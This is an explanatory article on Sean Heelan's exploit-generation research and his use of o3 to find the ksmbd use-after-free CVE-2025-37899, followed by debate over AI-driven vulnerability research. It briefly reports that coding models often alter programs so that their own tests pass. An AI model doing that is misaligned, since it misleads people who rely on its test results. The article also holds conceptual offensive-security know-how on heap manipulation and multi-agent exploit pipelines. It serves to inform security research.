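# Sean Heelan and the use of OpenAI's o3 to find a Linux kernel zero-day

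## Sean Heelan's career and the automation of exploit writing before language models

Sean Heelan is a security researcher who has worked intermittently since 2008 on getting computers to find software flaws and write programs that exploit them. In May 2025, he described how OpenAI's language model o3 had found a previously unknown flaw in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. He had earlier tried to automate related parts of this work with older tools and published fairly precise accounts of where they failed.

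### Flaws, exploits and two ways of searching for them

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something it should not. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to achieve the attacker's goal, which is often running commands on somebody else's machine. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about and so have not fixed. Once somebody discloses it, it usually gets a CVE number, a public identifier such as CVE-2025-37899.

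The flaw that o3 found was a use-after-free, in which a program goes on using a piece of memory after releasing it. For example, a chat program might keep a block of memory for each logged-in user, holding the user's name and a mark showing whether they are an administrator. When Ann logs out, the program releases her block, but another part of the program still has the block's address and has yet to check Ann's mark. Before it does, Bob sends a message, and the program stores his text in the released block. The check then reads a letter of Bob's message as Ann's administrator mark, so if Bob knows about the flaw, he can choose that letter to control the result. Heelan's 2009 post *Finding use-after-free bugs with static analysis* already discussed how to detect such flaws by examining code without running it, and how to limit false positives (reports of vulnerabilities that do not exist).

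Most of his own tools dealt with a different mistake, the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and the excess overwrites whatever comes next. On the stack, where a program keeps the working data of the functions it is running, the excess can overwrite the return address, which is where the processor continues when a function ends. On the heap, a program takes blocks of whatever size it needs and returns them later. An overflow there damages the neighbouring block, and which block that is depends on the heap layout, the arrangement of blocks on the heap.

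Fuzzing searches for flaws by running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. It requires little understanding of the program and works well on large ones. "Greybox" fuzzing takes light measurements during each run and uses them to choose what to try next. Symbolic execution treats the input as a set of unknowns, like x and y in algebra. It follows the program's instructions, collects the conditions the unknowns must meet to reach a given point, and passes them to a solver that finds actual values. This is far more precise than fuzzing, but every branch in the code can add paths to consider, and the method becomes very slow on a program the size of a web browser.

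### Working life

Heelan writes on his website's *About Me* page that he first worked on automatic exploit generation, the research field that tries to make programs write exploits, during his master's degree in 2008. He finished his thesis at Oxford in 2009 and joined the security company Immunity, where he looked for vulnerabilities and wrote exploits by hand until 2012. He also led the research on ILLITHID, a project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. ILLITHID was a model checker, a tool that systematically explores the states a program can reach, and it let a human expert add annotations and steer the analysis. His *Research & Publications* list includes a November 2011 magazine article titled "Vulnerability Detection Systems: Think Cyborg, Not Robot".

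In 2012 he started Persistence Labs, which sold software for tracking how data moves through a running program. He returned to Oxford for a doctorate in 2016, co-founded Optimyze in 2019, and completed his thesis in 2020. Optimyze made a profiler, a tool that measures where the computers in a data centre spend their time. Elastic, a software company, bought Optimyze in late 2021. Heelan led profiling work there and, around the release of GPT-4, started the team that built Elastic's AI agent for monitoring systems. He has worked independently since 2023, and in July 2026 his website listed his current work as independent research on automating vulnerability research and exploit generation with language models.

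### The master's thesis

Testing tools routinely produce many inputs that crash a program, and writing an exploit is often the only reliable way to find out which crashes matter. In his 2009 MSc thesis, *Automatic Generation of Control Flow Hijacking Exploits for Software Vulnerabilities*, Heelan set out to automate exploit writing by turning a crashing input into one that runs code the attacker chooses.

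His tool ran the program on the crashing input and tracked where the input's bytes went in memory and how the program changed them. From this record it built a logical formula describing how the input determined the program's state at the crash. It then added the condition that the processor ends up executing the attacker's code, and used a solver to find an input that satisfied both. The simplest case was a stack overflow that overwrites a return address. The tool also handled overflows that corrupt a function pointer (a stored address of code to run later) or the destination of a memory write. Heelan (2009), in *Game Over! Thank you for playing Academia*, reported that the implementation was about 7,000 lines of C++ and worked on a number of benchmarks, including a vulnerability in a large, real server program.

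The conditions were easy. A mitigation is a protection that makes vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them, and the thesis allowed for only one, address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which puts a program's memory at unpredictable addresses. The user also had to supply the attack code. With data tracking, a command that normally takes milliseconds took about 20 seconds. In a post on the prototype, *Automatic exploit generation*, Heelan complained that every new class of flaw meant more hand-coding, and concluded that a tool to assist exploit writers might be better than one that tried to replace them.

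Heelan sharply criticised stronger claims about automatic exploit generation. *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) presented a Carnegie Mellon University system that both found vulnerabilities and wrote exploits for them. It analysed 14 open-source projects and produced 16 exploits, two of them for zero-days. The paper claimed that practical automatic exploit generation "fundamentally changes the perceived capabilities of attackers". In *Misleading the Public for Fun and Profit*, Heelan replied that he had built such a system and that it would not break into any program on a modern operating system with the kinds of vulnerabilities people typically see. He estimated that it needed at least two more years of development, and that even then it would only augment a skilled person. At Immunity, he had watched beginners who had never seen a debugger write exploits of the same standard as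 *AEG*'s within a couple of days.

Heelan was a rival in a small field, and a descendant of the Carnegie Mellon system won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between fully automatic attack and defence systems. But his objection looks right on one technical point. The *AEG* paper called the extension to heap overflows straightforward. These tools analysed only the crashing run, and Heelan thought that run does not normally contain the information needed to arrange the heap.

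### Heap layout as a search problem

An attacker exploiting a heap overflow wants a particular object, such as one that holds a function pointer, to sit directly after the block that overflows. The attacker can't request this placement directly. The allocator, the component that hands out heap memory, places each block in a location that depends on which blocks the program has already allocated and freed. The attacker can influence that history only through the program's ordinary functions, which usually make unwanted allocations too, called noise. Creating a user account, for instance, might allocate the name the attacker needs, plus a record and an identifier that get in the way. Experts worked around this by hand, studying the allocator's internals and then opening and filling gaps in memory until the right two blocks were adjacent.

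Heelan, Melham and Kroening presented the first automatic method in *Automatic Heap Layout Manipulation for Exploitation*, a 2018 paper for the USENIX Security conference. The method is simple. It generates a random sequence of allocations and releases, runs it, and measures the distance between the two blocks, repeating with new sequences until the distance is right. To avoid hopeless candidates, it limits the length of the sequences and the ratio of allocations to releases. Random search can be expected to work because a layout problem tends to have many solutions. The two blocks can be anywhere in memory as long as they are neighbours, and the order in which gaps open and close usually does not matter. Random search also needs no model of the allocator, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

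The researchers first tried the search on 2,592 artificial problems across three widely used allocators, with up to 500,000 attempts at each problem. Without noise, it solved 99% to 100% of the problems on two of the allocators and 72% on the third, tcmalloc, which keeps blocks of different sizes in separate areas and so restricts which blocks can be neighbours. With a single noisy allocation on each side of the first block, the search solved around half of the problems on each allocator. With four, it solved between 33% and 41%.

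They then built a system called SHRIKE for the PHP interpreter, the program that runs code written in PHP, a programming language common on web servers. SHRIKE took code fragments from PHP's own test suite, varied them, and recorded what each one did to the heap so that it could use them in its search. The exploit writer supplied a partly finished exploit with markers showing which two blocks had to be adjacent, and SHRIKE filled in the rest.

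The test paired each of three known vulnerabilities with ten target objects, making 30 problems, and allowed 12 hours per problem on an 80-core server. SHRIKE solved 21 of them (all 15 without noise and 6 of the 15 with it), and the successes took under ten minutes on average. Eight of the nine failures came from one vulnerability, whose overflowing block has a size that PHP constantly uses for other things. SHRIKE solved 19 of the 20 problems for the other two vulnerabilities, so the overall 70% success rate reflects the choice of vulnerabilities as much as the method.

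All of these results assume a deterministic allocator, a known starting state of the heap, and nobody else using the heap at the same time. Heelan and colleagues thought these assumptions were realistic for many attacks by someone who already has an account on the machine. For attacks over a network, the starting state is usually unknown.

### Gollum: a solver for each stage

SHRIKE left the rest of the exploit to a person. Heelan, Melham and Kroening (2019), in *Gollum*, a paper for the ACM CCS conference, automated the remaining steps for heap overflows in interpreters. Gollum needs a short piece of code that triggers the overflow and the interpreter's test suite. It then works through separate stages:

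1. It inserts the trigger into the existing tests, at each point where a test might create or change something on the heap. The tests supply objects worth corrupting and code that later uses them. For PHP this turns about 12,000 tests into roughly 100,000 new programs per vulnerability.
2. It runs each program under a special allocator, ShapeShifter, which can place any chosen object directly after the overflowing block. Trying every promising neighbour takes about 2.7 million runs for PHP.
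3. For each useful-looking crash it changes values in the input and observes what changes in the processor and memory, to learn how much the attacker controls. A crash with enough control is a "primitive", a building block for an exploit.
4. It turns a primitive into an exploit that opens a command shell, and checks by running it. At this point the exploit works only under ShapeShifter.
5. It searches for a way to get the same layout from the real allocator.

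Finding a real layout can take much longer than building the rest of the exploit, so Gollum first assumes it has the layout and checks whether that layout would be useful, an approach called lazy resolution. Dividing the work into stages also made fuzzing-style search practical. Fuzzing for a complete exploit gives almost no indication of whether an attempt was close, but attempts at the layout can be scored by the distance between the two blocks.

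Gollum's last stage used that score in a genetic algorithm, which replaced SHRIKE's random search. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, alters and recombines them, and favours those that bring the blocks closer together. On 50 PHP layout problems, it solved 83% on average, compared with just over 60% for random search, and it solved more than 75% within five minutes.

To test the full system, the researchers put ten patched vulnerabilities back into PHP (about 1.1 million lines of code) and Python (about 450,000). Gollum produced a working exploit for every one, including five that had no public exploit. The search for primitives took about 6 to 18 hours per vulnerability, and the first complete exploit then took less than an hour.

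Gollum's ten-out-of-ten result is less impressive because, as the paper acknowledges, the researchers chose vulnerabilities that it could handle, namely overflows that write a long enough unbroken run of attacker-controlled data. They discarded one PHP flaw that corrupts only every eighth byte, although a human exploit writer could have used it. They also counted one flaw twice, because it is in an image library that both interpreters can load. They assumed that the user already had a way around ASLR, that the target lacked control-flow integrity, a mitigation that restricts where a program can jump, and that the heap was as predictable as in the 2018 work. Heelan and his colleagues wrote that they were "several steps" from automatically exploiting a hard target such as the Chrome browser on Windows 10.

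### What the tools still could not do

The doctoral thesis, *Greybox automatic exploit generation for heap overflows in language interpreters*, combined the two systems. In *PhD Thesis*, a summary on his blog, Heelan (2020) wrote that when he returned to the field in 2016, every exploit generator he knew of, including his own from 2009 and all the entrants in the Cyber Grand Challenge, had made the same mistake. They tried to convert a crashing input into an exploit in a single step. A human exploit writer treats the crash as a starting point, often throws away most of the original input, and writes what amounts to a program with several phases.

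The tools also had no role for a human partner and no concept of primitives, and hardly anyone used fuzzing for anything beyond finding the flaw. Almost all the systems still dealt with stack overflows. Nobody was working on interpreters, browsers, kernels, or information leaks, which reveal memory addresses and so defeat ASLR. Heelan suspected that the methods were crude because the targets were easy, since anyone who took on a kernel or a browser would have had to think in stages from the start.

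In 2020, Heelan expected automated exploit writing to use fuzzing-like search on small tasks, with symbolic execution playing a limited role and templates letting a person fill in whatever the machine could not. His forecast did not include language models. His doctorate did not cover kernels or information leaks, and five years later o3 found its zero-day in a kernel. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, then had language-model agents write exploits for another interpreter, this time with modern mitigations in place and the starting state of the heap unknown.

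## The o3 experiment: a known bug found again and an unknown one discovered

In spring 2025, Heelan was taking a break from building language-model tools by auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. When OpenAI released o3, he decided to test it on the vulnerabilities he had already found in ksmbd by hand. He described the results that May in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*.

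### The test case

The test used CVE-2025-37778, a use-after-free in ksmbd's handling of logins through Kerberos, a system for proving identity across a network. ksmbd keeps a session record for each logged-in client, which points to a separate user record that identifies the client. When a client with a valid session asked to log in again, ksmbd released the user record before checking the new login. The programmers seem to have assumed that the Kerberos code would replace the record or that, if the login failed, nothing would touch the old one. Both assumptions were wrong, and a failed login could leave the session pointing at released memory, which other code then read.

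Heelan thought this was a good test partly because an attacker can reach the code over a network. Finding the flaw also takes some reasoning about how the session can already be valid, how the Kerberos code can finish without replacing the record, and where ksmbd might use the record afterwards. But he could explain all of it to a colleague in ten minutes, and it requires little knowledge of the rest of the kernel. He calculated that all the ksmbd functions between the arrival of a packet and the flaw total about 3,300 lines.

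The flaw was also new, which matters because a model might recall a published bug without analysing the code. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-37778* (2025), dates from 1 May 2025, about two weeks after o3's release.

### What Heelan gave o3

Heelan wanted to know how o3 would perform inside an automatic bug-finding system, so he needed to choose code by a rule such a system could follow. Giving o3 the whole codebase was impractical, because models can only take in a limited amount of text and do worse as the amount grows. ksmbd has a separate function, called a handler, for each SMB command, such as logging in or writing to a file. Heelan included the login handler and every function it reaches within three levels of calls. He added the code that reads a request from the network, picks a handler and closes the connection afterwards. Without it, o3 would have had to guess how ksmbd had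 set up its data, and would have produced more false positives. The selected code came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes).

This rule helped o3 more than it might seem, because Heelan chose a depth of three knowing he needed it to include everything relevant to the known bug. A system looking for unknown flaws can't choose its depth that way, though it could try several.

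In his main instructions, *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, Heelan asked o3 to look specifically for use-after-free vulnerabilities. He wanted it to describe step by step how the program reaches the flaw, check every condition along the way, and ask for any important definition that was missing. He also told o3 that reporting nothing was better than reporting a false positive or a hypothetical flaw. Heelan had not run enough tests to know whether any of this helped, and he compared the prompt to saying a prayer.

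In a shorter background text, *ksmbd_explainer.prompt*, Heelan described ksmbd's structure, which parts o3 could trust, and how attackers can connect. He also mentioned that ksmbd handles connections in separate threads (strands of execution that can run at the same time) and that "concurrent processing is possible", which is a useful hint for anyone looking for flaws that depend on timing.

o3 had no tools. It could not run ksmbd, open other files or test a suspicion. It read one prompt and wrote one answer, so it was not working as an agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can act, see the result and try again. Heelan supplied the code, the class of flaw and the background text, and he read the reports to decide which were true. That last job required real expertise. o3's reports looked like condensed bug reports from a human, and some were too brief to be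 clear, so he had to check them against the code.

### Results on the known bug

Heelan ran the prompt 100 times. o3 found the bug in 8 runs and wrongly concluded in another 66 that the code had no bug. He counted 28 reports as false positives. These figures add up to 102, perhaps because a run or two produced more than one false report, but he does not explain the discrepancy. Either way, there were about three and a half false reports for every true one.

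Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan described o3 as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7 on this benchmark, but o3's 8 successes to Sonnet 3.7's 3 are weak evidence of any difference. If the two models were equally good, their 11 successes would split at least this unevenly about 21% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.2). The evidence that o3 outperforms Sonnet 3.5 is much stronger, at 8 successes to 0 (p ≈ 0.007).

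Sonnet 3.7 may also have been at a disadvantage. Its reports read like a stream of thought, and a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday* suspected that Heelan had not given it separate space to think before answering. More importantly, all of these runs concern a single bug. Another thousand runs would make the 8% estimate more precise, but they would not show how often o3 finds other flaws.

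The experiment is also hard to replicate exactly, because Heelan deleted the original code file afterward and had to regenerate it for publication. He believed the new file was effectively identical but had not rerun the experiment.

### What an 8% success rate is worth

Even an 8% success rate per run is useful, because a computer can repeat the run without anyone's help. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is $1 - (1 - p)^n$. At 8%, ten runs give a 57% chance of finding the bug, and 28 runs give a 90% chance. Reaching 90% takes 76 runs at a 3% success rate and about 230 at 1%.

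It is reasonable to treat the runs as independent, since each starts afresh from the same prompt. Assuming that the 8% rate applies to other flaws is much less safe. The rate may be zero for some of them, in which case no number of runs would find them.

More runs also take longer to review. At the rates in this test, 28 runs would produce about two true reports and eight false ones. Heelan already knew about the bug, but someone who didn't would have to investigate all ten.

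The success rate also depends on the model and the method for selecting code. In an August 2025 post collected by the security company Intruder, noperator wrote that GPT-5 could "reliably reproduce" the discovery of CVE-2025-37778 with Slice, a tool that uses existing code-analysis software. The post gave no success rate, so the result is hard to compare with Heelan's 8%.

### The larger test and the new flaw

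Next, Heelan gave o3 all of ksmbd's command handlers at once. With the code for setting up and closing connections, this came to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens, nearly four times as much as before. If o3 could handle that, a bug-finding tool could simply give it entire files.

Heelan again did 100 runs, and o3 found the known bug in only one, down from eight. He called this a clear drop, and the difference is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p ≈ 0.035). But among o3's other reports he came across a similar vulnerability that he had not known about, in the handler for logging off. It became CVE-2025-37899.

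SMB allows a client to open a second connection and attach it to an existing session, so that two connections share one session record and one user record. The flaw arises when both are active:

1. A thread starts working on a request from the second connection, such as writing to a file. It will need the user record along the way.
2. The first connection logs off. The logoff handler waits for that connection's own requests to finish, but not for those on the second connection.
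3. The handler releases the user record.
4. The thread serving the second connection, which is still working, reads the record that the handler has just released.

Programs commonly prevent this with a reference count, which tracks how many parts of a program are using an object so that the program releases it only when the count reaches zero. The session record already had one. Jeon had added it in *ksmbd: fix user-after-free from session log off* after Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which collects vulnerability reports, reported a similar timing problem. But the user record that the session record pointed to had no reference count, and o3 identified this gap in its report.

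As far as Heelan knew, nobody had publicly discussed a language model finding a vulnerability of this kind. The new flaw was closely related to the known one, since both involved releasing the same user record too early. Still, I think finding it is better evidence of o3's usefulness than the 8% figure, because Heelan couldn't have tailored the code selection to a flaw he didn't know existed.

Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50 "in this case". If each false report took ten minutes to dismiss, finding one real flaw would take more than eight hours of reading. It's not clear how he arrived at the ratio, and he did not publish the number of runs that reported the new flaw. A June 2025 Telegram post indexed by CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, took the ratio to mean that o3 found the flaw in about one of every 50 runs. The ratio does not imply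 this, because a run can produce several reports or none.

### The inadequate fix

The new report also exposed a mistake in Heelan's own fix for the Kerberos bug, *ksmbd: Fix dangling pointer in krb_authenticate*. The fix made ksmbd clear the session's pointer to the user record immediately after releasing the record, so that later code would find an empty pointer instead of a stale address.

But the logoff handler already cleared the pointer in the same way, and it was still vulnerable. A thread serving another connection can pick up the old address in the short time after the handler releases the memory and before it clears the pointer. The Kerberos code did not prevent this either. Heelan had used shared sessions to reach an earlier ksmbd flaw, but he did not think of them when he wrote the fix.

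He then went back through o3's reports on the Kerberos bug. In some, o3 had made the same mistake he had, but in others it had explained that clearing the pointer was insufficient because two connections can share a session. Heelan concluded that, in theory, he would have written a better fix if he had used o3 from the start. He said "in theory" because there were so many false positives that he might not have read each report closely enough to notice the flaw in his fix. The sample is also small, as only eight runs had found the bug, and he did not say how many of them got the fix right.

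Heelan's second fix stopped ksmbd from releasing the record at that point. If the session already has a user, ksmbd now keeps the existing record, compares it with the newly authenticated user, and refuses the login if the two differ. The first fix had already shipped in Linux 6.14.4, and the second followed in 6.14.6. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-37924* (2025) records the remaining flaw under its own CVE number.

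### How serious the new flaw was

Heelan (2025) also wrote the fix for CVE-2025-37899, which only deletes four lines so that logging off no longer releases the user record. A maintainer committed it on 25 April 2025. Torvalds, in *Merge tag 'v6.15-rc4-ksmbd-server-fixes'*, then merged it into the main kernel along with the second Kerberos fix, in a batch the maintainers described as fixing three "potential" use-after-frees. OSV's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) dates the flaw's publication to 20 May, so a fix existed before Heelan's blog post appeared. Some older kernels took longer to fix, and Kalashnikov, in *ksmbd: fix use-after-free in session logoff*, later proposed the same change for the 6.6 series.

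Heelan called the vulnerability remote, but several databases list it as local, which would mean that the attacker needs access to the machine itself. They use CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899* shows three different assessments side by side:

| Assessment | Score | Attack vector | Difficulty | Worst expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cve.org | 8.8 | Network | Low | Attacker reads or changes data, or crashes the system |
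| NVD | 7.8 | Local | Low | Attacker reads or changes data, or crashes the system |
| Red Hat | 4.7 | Local | High | Attacker crashes the system |

GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-37899* (2025) confirms that the 7.8 score comes from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST. NVD added it in November 2025, according to the history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025). The 8.8 presumably comes from the Linux kernel project, which assigned the CVE number. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for kernel.org as of 06/15/2026* (2026) shows that the project also scores the severity of its own vulnerabilities, and that its scores sometimes differ from NIST's.

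The kernel project looks right on this point and NVD wrong, because ksmbd is a network server and an attacker's requests reach it over the network. For another ksmbd timing flaw from the same batch, also scored 8.8, MITRE's *CVE-2025-37926* (2025) gives the project's reasoning that the whole attack happens over the network but requires a valid account, though a low-privileged one is enough. NVD also lists the leftover Kerberos flaw, CVE-2025-37924, as local, while the kernel project lists it as a network flaw and scores it 9.8.

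Calling CVE-2025-37899 "remote" is accurate, but the attack only works on machines running ksmbd, and all three assessments of the bug assume that the attacker already has some privileges.

The flaw's potential damage is less clear. According to o3's report, it leads to "arbitrary code execution in kernel context", which would give an attacker control of the machine, but the outcome depends on timing. If the second thread reads the pointer after the handler releases the record but before it clears the pointer, the thread gets the address of released memory, which an attacker might be able to exploit. If the thread reads the pointer after the handler has cleared it, the likely result is a crash. Red Hat's lower score is consistent with an attack that is hard to time and achieves only a crash.

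There is no good public evidence that anyone has turned the flaw into a working exploit. NVD tags Heelan's post and its Hacker News discussion as "Exploit", and CVELogic's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) rates the flaw "Exploit Available" based on two indexed references, probably the same two pages. But the post explains the flaw without demonstrating an attack, and Heelan's accompanying repository contains only prompts, ksmbd code, a readme and two sample reports about the older Kerberos bug. Tenable's *CVE-2025-37899* links to someone else's repository named after the flaw, but the name alone does not show that it contains a working exploit. VulDB's *Linux Kernel up to 6.12.27/6.14.5/6.15-rc4 ksmbd smb2_sess_setup use after free* lists no available exploit. OpenCVE's record gives an estimated probability of exploitation below 1% and shows that the flaw is not in the US government's catalogue of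 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

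## What Heelan concluded from o3, and how others responded

Heelan's main conclusion was that o3 had made language models worth an expert's time on real problems. He wrote that models since GPT-4 had shown promise but had never quite lived up to it. He also made several more specific claims, most of which readers disputed within days. Work published in 2026 has settled some of them.

### Whether experts would keep their jobs

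Heelan told expert vulnerability researchers that "the machines aren't about to replace you". He expected o3 to make them much more productive. He thought that even if models never improved again, everyone in the field should work out which parts of their job o3 could help with and build the tools to use it.

Ten months later, Thomas Ptacek, who had found and exploited vulnerabilities for a living for 15 years, predicted in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that AI agents would soon take over most human vulnerability research. He argued that the work suits language models unusually well because they have absorbed huge amounts of source code and every documented class of flaw. Finding a vulnerability mostly means matching code to a known class and working out whether an attacker can reach it. An exploit either works or doesn't, so an agent can test its own progress, and it never gets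 bored. Ptacek also thought that a shortage of skilled attention had protected most software. Experts studied valuable targets such as browsers and ignored routers, printers and hospital systems, but agents would let attackers target everything.

Ptacek's main evidence came from Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, whose team had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities. Carlini's script repeatedly prompted Claude to look for a vulnerability in a project, starting from a different source file each time, and then to verify each report in a separate run. Ptacek put the success rate of this process at almost 100%.

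None of the veteran researchers Ptacek consulted disputed the direction of his forecast, but some thought he overstated it. One expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult even after flaws became easy to find. Another pointed out that many techniques have never been written down and agents might not be able to reinvent them. Ptacek accepted that this left room for people at the very top of the field.

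Heelan's reassurance was right about o3, which needed an expert to choose the code and check the results, but it soon became outdated as a guide to the next few years. In January 2026, Heelan himself forecast that computing budgets would soon matter more than the number of skilled people. That July, in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World*, Josh Aas of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group doubted that human researchers would be more effective than models at reducing the number of vulnerabilities in a codebase.

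### How much code a model can handle

Heelan also wrote that o3 had a "reasonable chance" of solving, or helping to solve, any problem that fits in fewer than 10,000 lines of code. This was a rule of thumb, as he had tested only two sizes, and o3's success rate fell from 8% at 3,300 lines to 1% at 12,000. On the discussion site Lemmy, the user WalnutLum objected that o3 reached the 8% rate only on code that Heelan already knew contained the bug. That is a fair criticism of the 8%, but o3 found the new flaw in the larger test, which exceeded Heelan's 10,000-line limit.

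The limit soon mattered less, because agents can choose what to read. Carlini gave Claude a whole project and a file to start exploring from. With a different starting file, each run took a different route through the code. Ptacek had imagined that such an agent would need fuzzers, model checkers and other analysis tools, but Carlini got his results without them.

### Whether o3 was reasoning

Heelan thought that language models are far closer in creativity, flexibility and generality to a human code auditor than to fuzzing or symbolic execution. Ryan, a commenter on his blog, objected that models only predict sequences of characters and cannot reason about or understand code. Ryan was not surprised that the new bug closely resembled the one Heelan was testing with, and worried that security teams would trust models with analysis the models could not do.

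Heelan replied that he had given almost no thought to what reasoning is and cared only about whether he could build useful things. He wrote that readers could replace "comprehend" with "solve", and that he would say the same of a fuzzer that solved a similar problem. He found it a hindrance to believe that models reason, and preferred to treat a model like a fuzzer and sample from it repeatedly.

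This is consistent with his claim that models are closer to a human than to a fuzzer, which is about the range of problems they can solve rather than how to use them. A fuzzer could not have read the logoff code and explained that two connections might share a user record. But o3 gave that explanation in only some of its runs, so it made sense to run it many times and filter the results.

Heelan did not answer the point about resemblance, which is the stronger part of the objection. Both bugs free the same user record too early, and his prompt asked for use-after-frees and mentioned concurrency. The find is therefore little evidence of whether o3 could discover an unfamiliar kind of flaw. The result is still useful, since most vulnerabilities belong to familiar classes, and Ptacek recalled that his most impactful findings tended to be the boring ones.

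Another Lemmy user, utopiah, asked how existing analysis tools would have done on the same code. Heelan compared o3 only with other language models, so his experiment doesn't show this.

### False positives

Heelan estimated that o3 produced about 50 parts noise to one part signal, but he thought this was tolerable and that the ratio was "only going to get better". Many readers were less sure. In the Hacker News discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, Retr0id noted that Heelan knew the codebase well enough to separate real reports from false ones, which most users could not do. On Lemmy, drspod argued that Heelan would have found the second flaw himself by spending the same time reading the code. This is possible, although Heelan had already been auditing ksmbd by hand and had missed it.

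Several readers brought up curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers were receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. Willison (2026), in *ai-security-research*, collected statements by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. In May 2025, the month of Heelan's post, Stenberg announced an instant ban for anyone who submitted "AI slop" and compared the flood of reports to a denial-of-service attack. Unlike those reporters, Heelan had checked the model's output. FauxLiving drew this distinction on Lemmy, arguing that a researcher would rather go through 36 reports than read an entire codebase.

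A better answer was to automate the checking. One Hacker News user suggested that the model write tests for its own reports, and another replied that models often alter a program to make their tests pass. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a security researcher who posts as moyix, pointed out that an agent looking for vulnerabilities has to find an input that triggers the flaw in the unmodified software, as an attacker would, so it has no need to alter the program. Reliable detectors already exist for memory flaws. One of them, KASAN, reports memory errors in a running Linux kernel. Heelan made the same argument to Ryan, writing that it doesn't matter if 99% of the output is nonsense when there is a way to verify solutions.

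Such a verifier is better at confirming real flaws than at ruling out false ones. To confirm CVE-2025-37899, an agent would have to make two connections collide within a very short time. If it failed, the report might still be correct.

Reports did improve a great deal once agents could test their findings. Mathias Payer, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, described the change in April 2026. According to Payer (2026), in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, people in 2025 mostly asked a chatbot to find bugs in a file and write a report, much as Heelan had done. This sometimes worked very well but usually produced slop. The newer approach divides the work among several agents:

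1. The first agent reads the code file by file and lists possible flaws.
2. The second looks for a way to reach each suspect piece of code and discards reports where it finds none.
3. The third tries to trigger the flaw and keeps the cases that crash the program.
4. The fourth tries to turn the crashes into exploits.

Payer compared the first three stages to static analysis (examining code without running it), a crude form of symbolic execution, and fuzzing. Heelan had contrasted language models with largely the same techniques, and agents now imitate all three.

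Maintainers noticed the same improvement. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman said in March 2026 that AI-made reports had gone from obviously wrong to "good" and "real" about a month earlier. Willy Tarreau wrote that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years before, then around ten a week, and the increase was slop. In 2026 it was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. Aas wrote that an AI-written report in 2026 probably describes a real bug, though its assessment of the bug's severity or exploitability is often wrong.

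Heelan was right that the noise would fall, and it took less than a year. He did not foresee how much work the good reports would create. Tarreau's team had to bring in more maintainers and began to receive duplicate bug reports from different people every day. Stenberg was spending hours a day on reports, many of them "really good".

### Whether models help with fixes

Some of o3's reports explained why Heelan's first fix for the Kerberos bug was inadequate, so he thought o3 might have led him to a better one. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The closest large experiment is a 2026 study by the password-manager company 1Password, which had models write the fixes.

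*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on patching six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel and Chrome. All six were disclosed between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The researchers gave each model nine prompts per vulnerability, some containing wrong information, in three working environments. Twenty attempts at each combination produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the real fix.

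1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results for the remaining 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the models received only correct information and fell to 15% when they received wrong information about the cause or the fix.

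These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the two models also graded the patches. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile post on the security blog flyingpenguin, noted that the automated grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, the official fix that the graders used as a reference contained a mistake. The models repeated that mistake in 248 patches, and the graders caught it in only 24. The post's charge of deliberate deception is unconvincing, since the study itself documented these errors. Its technical criticism is sound, but it makes the models look worse. If the graders marked the other 224 patches as clean, the true share of clean fixes would be about 22%.

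The study also did not compare the models with people, who get such fixes wrong too. The kernel maintainers' first fix for this bug was defective, as Heelan's had been for the Kerberos bug. Many of the models' fixes failed in the same way as Heelan's. They blocked the route shown in the demonstration but missed a parallel route to the same flaw.

This is consistent with Heelan's view, because he was describing an expert who reads a model's explanations and then writes the fix. But the study suggests a risk in that approach. If he had told o3 that clearing the pointer was the right fix, it might well have agreed. He learned of the problem with that fix from reports that o3 wrote without seeing it.

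Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) is more favourable and calls model-written patches a practical approach. The Georgia Tech team tested ten agent configurations on 63 real crashes from a DARPA contest. Each agent received an input that triggered the crash and a log of the crash.

### Headlines about an AI "first"

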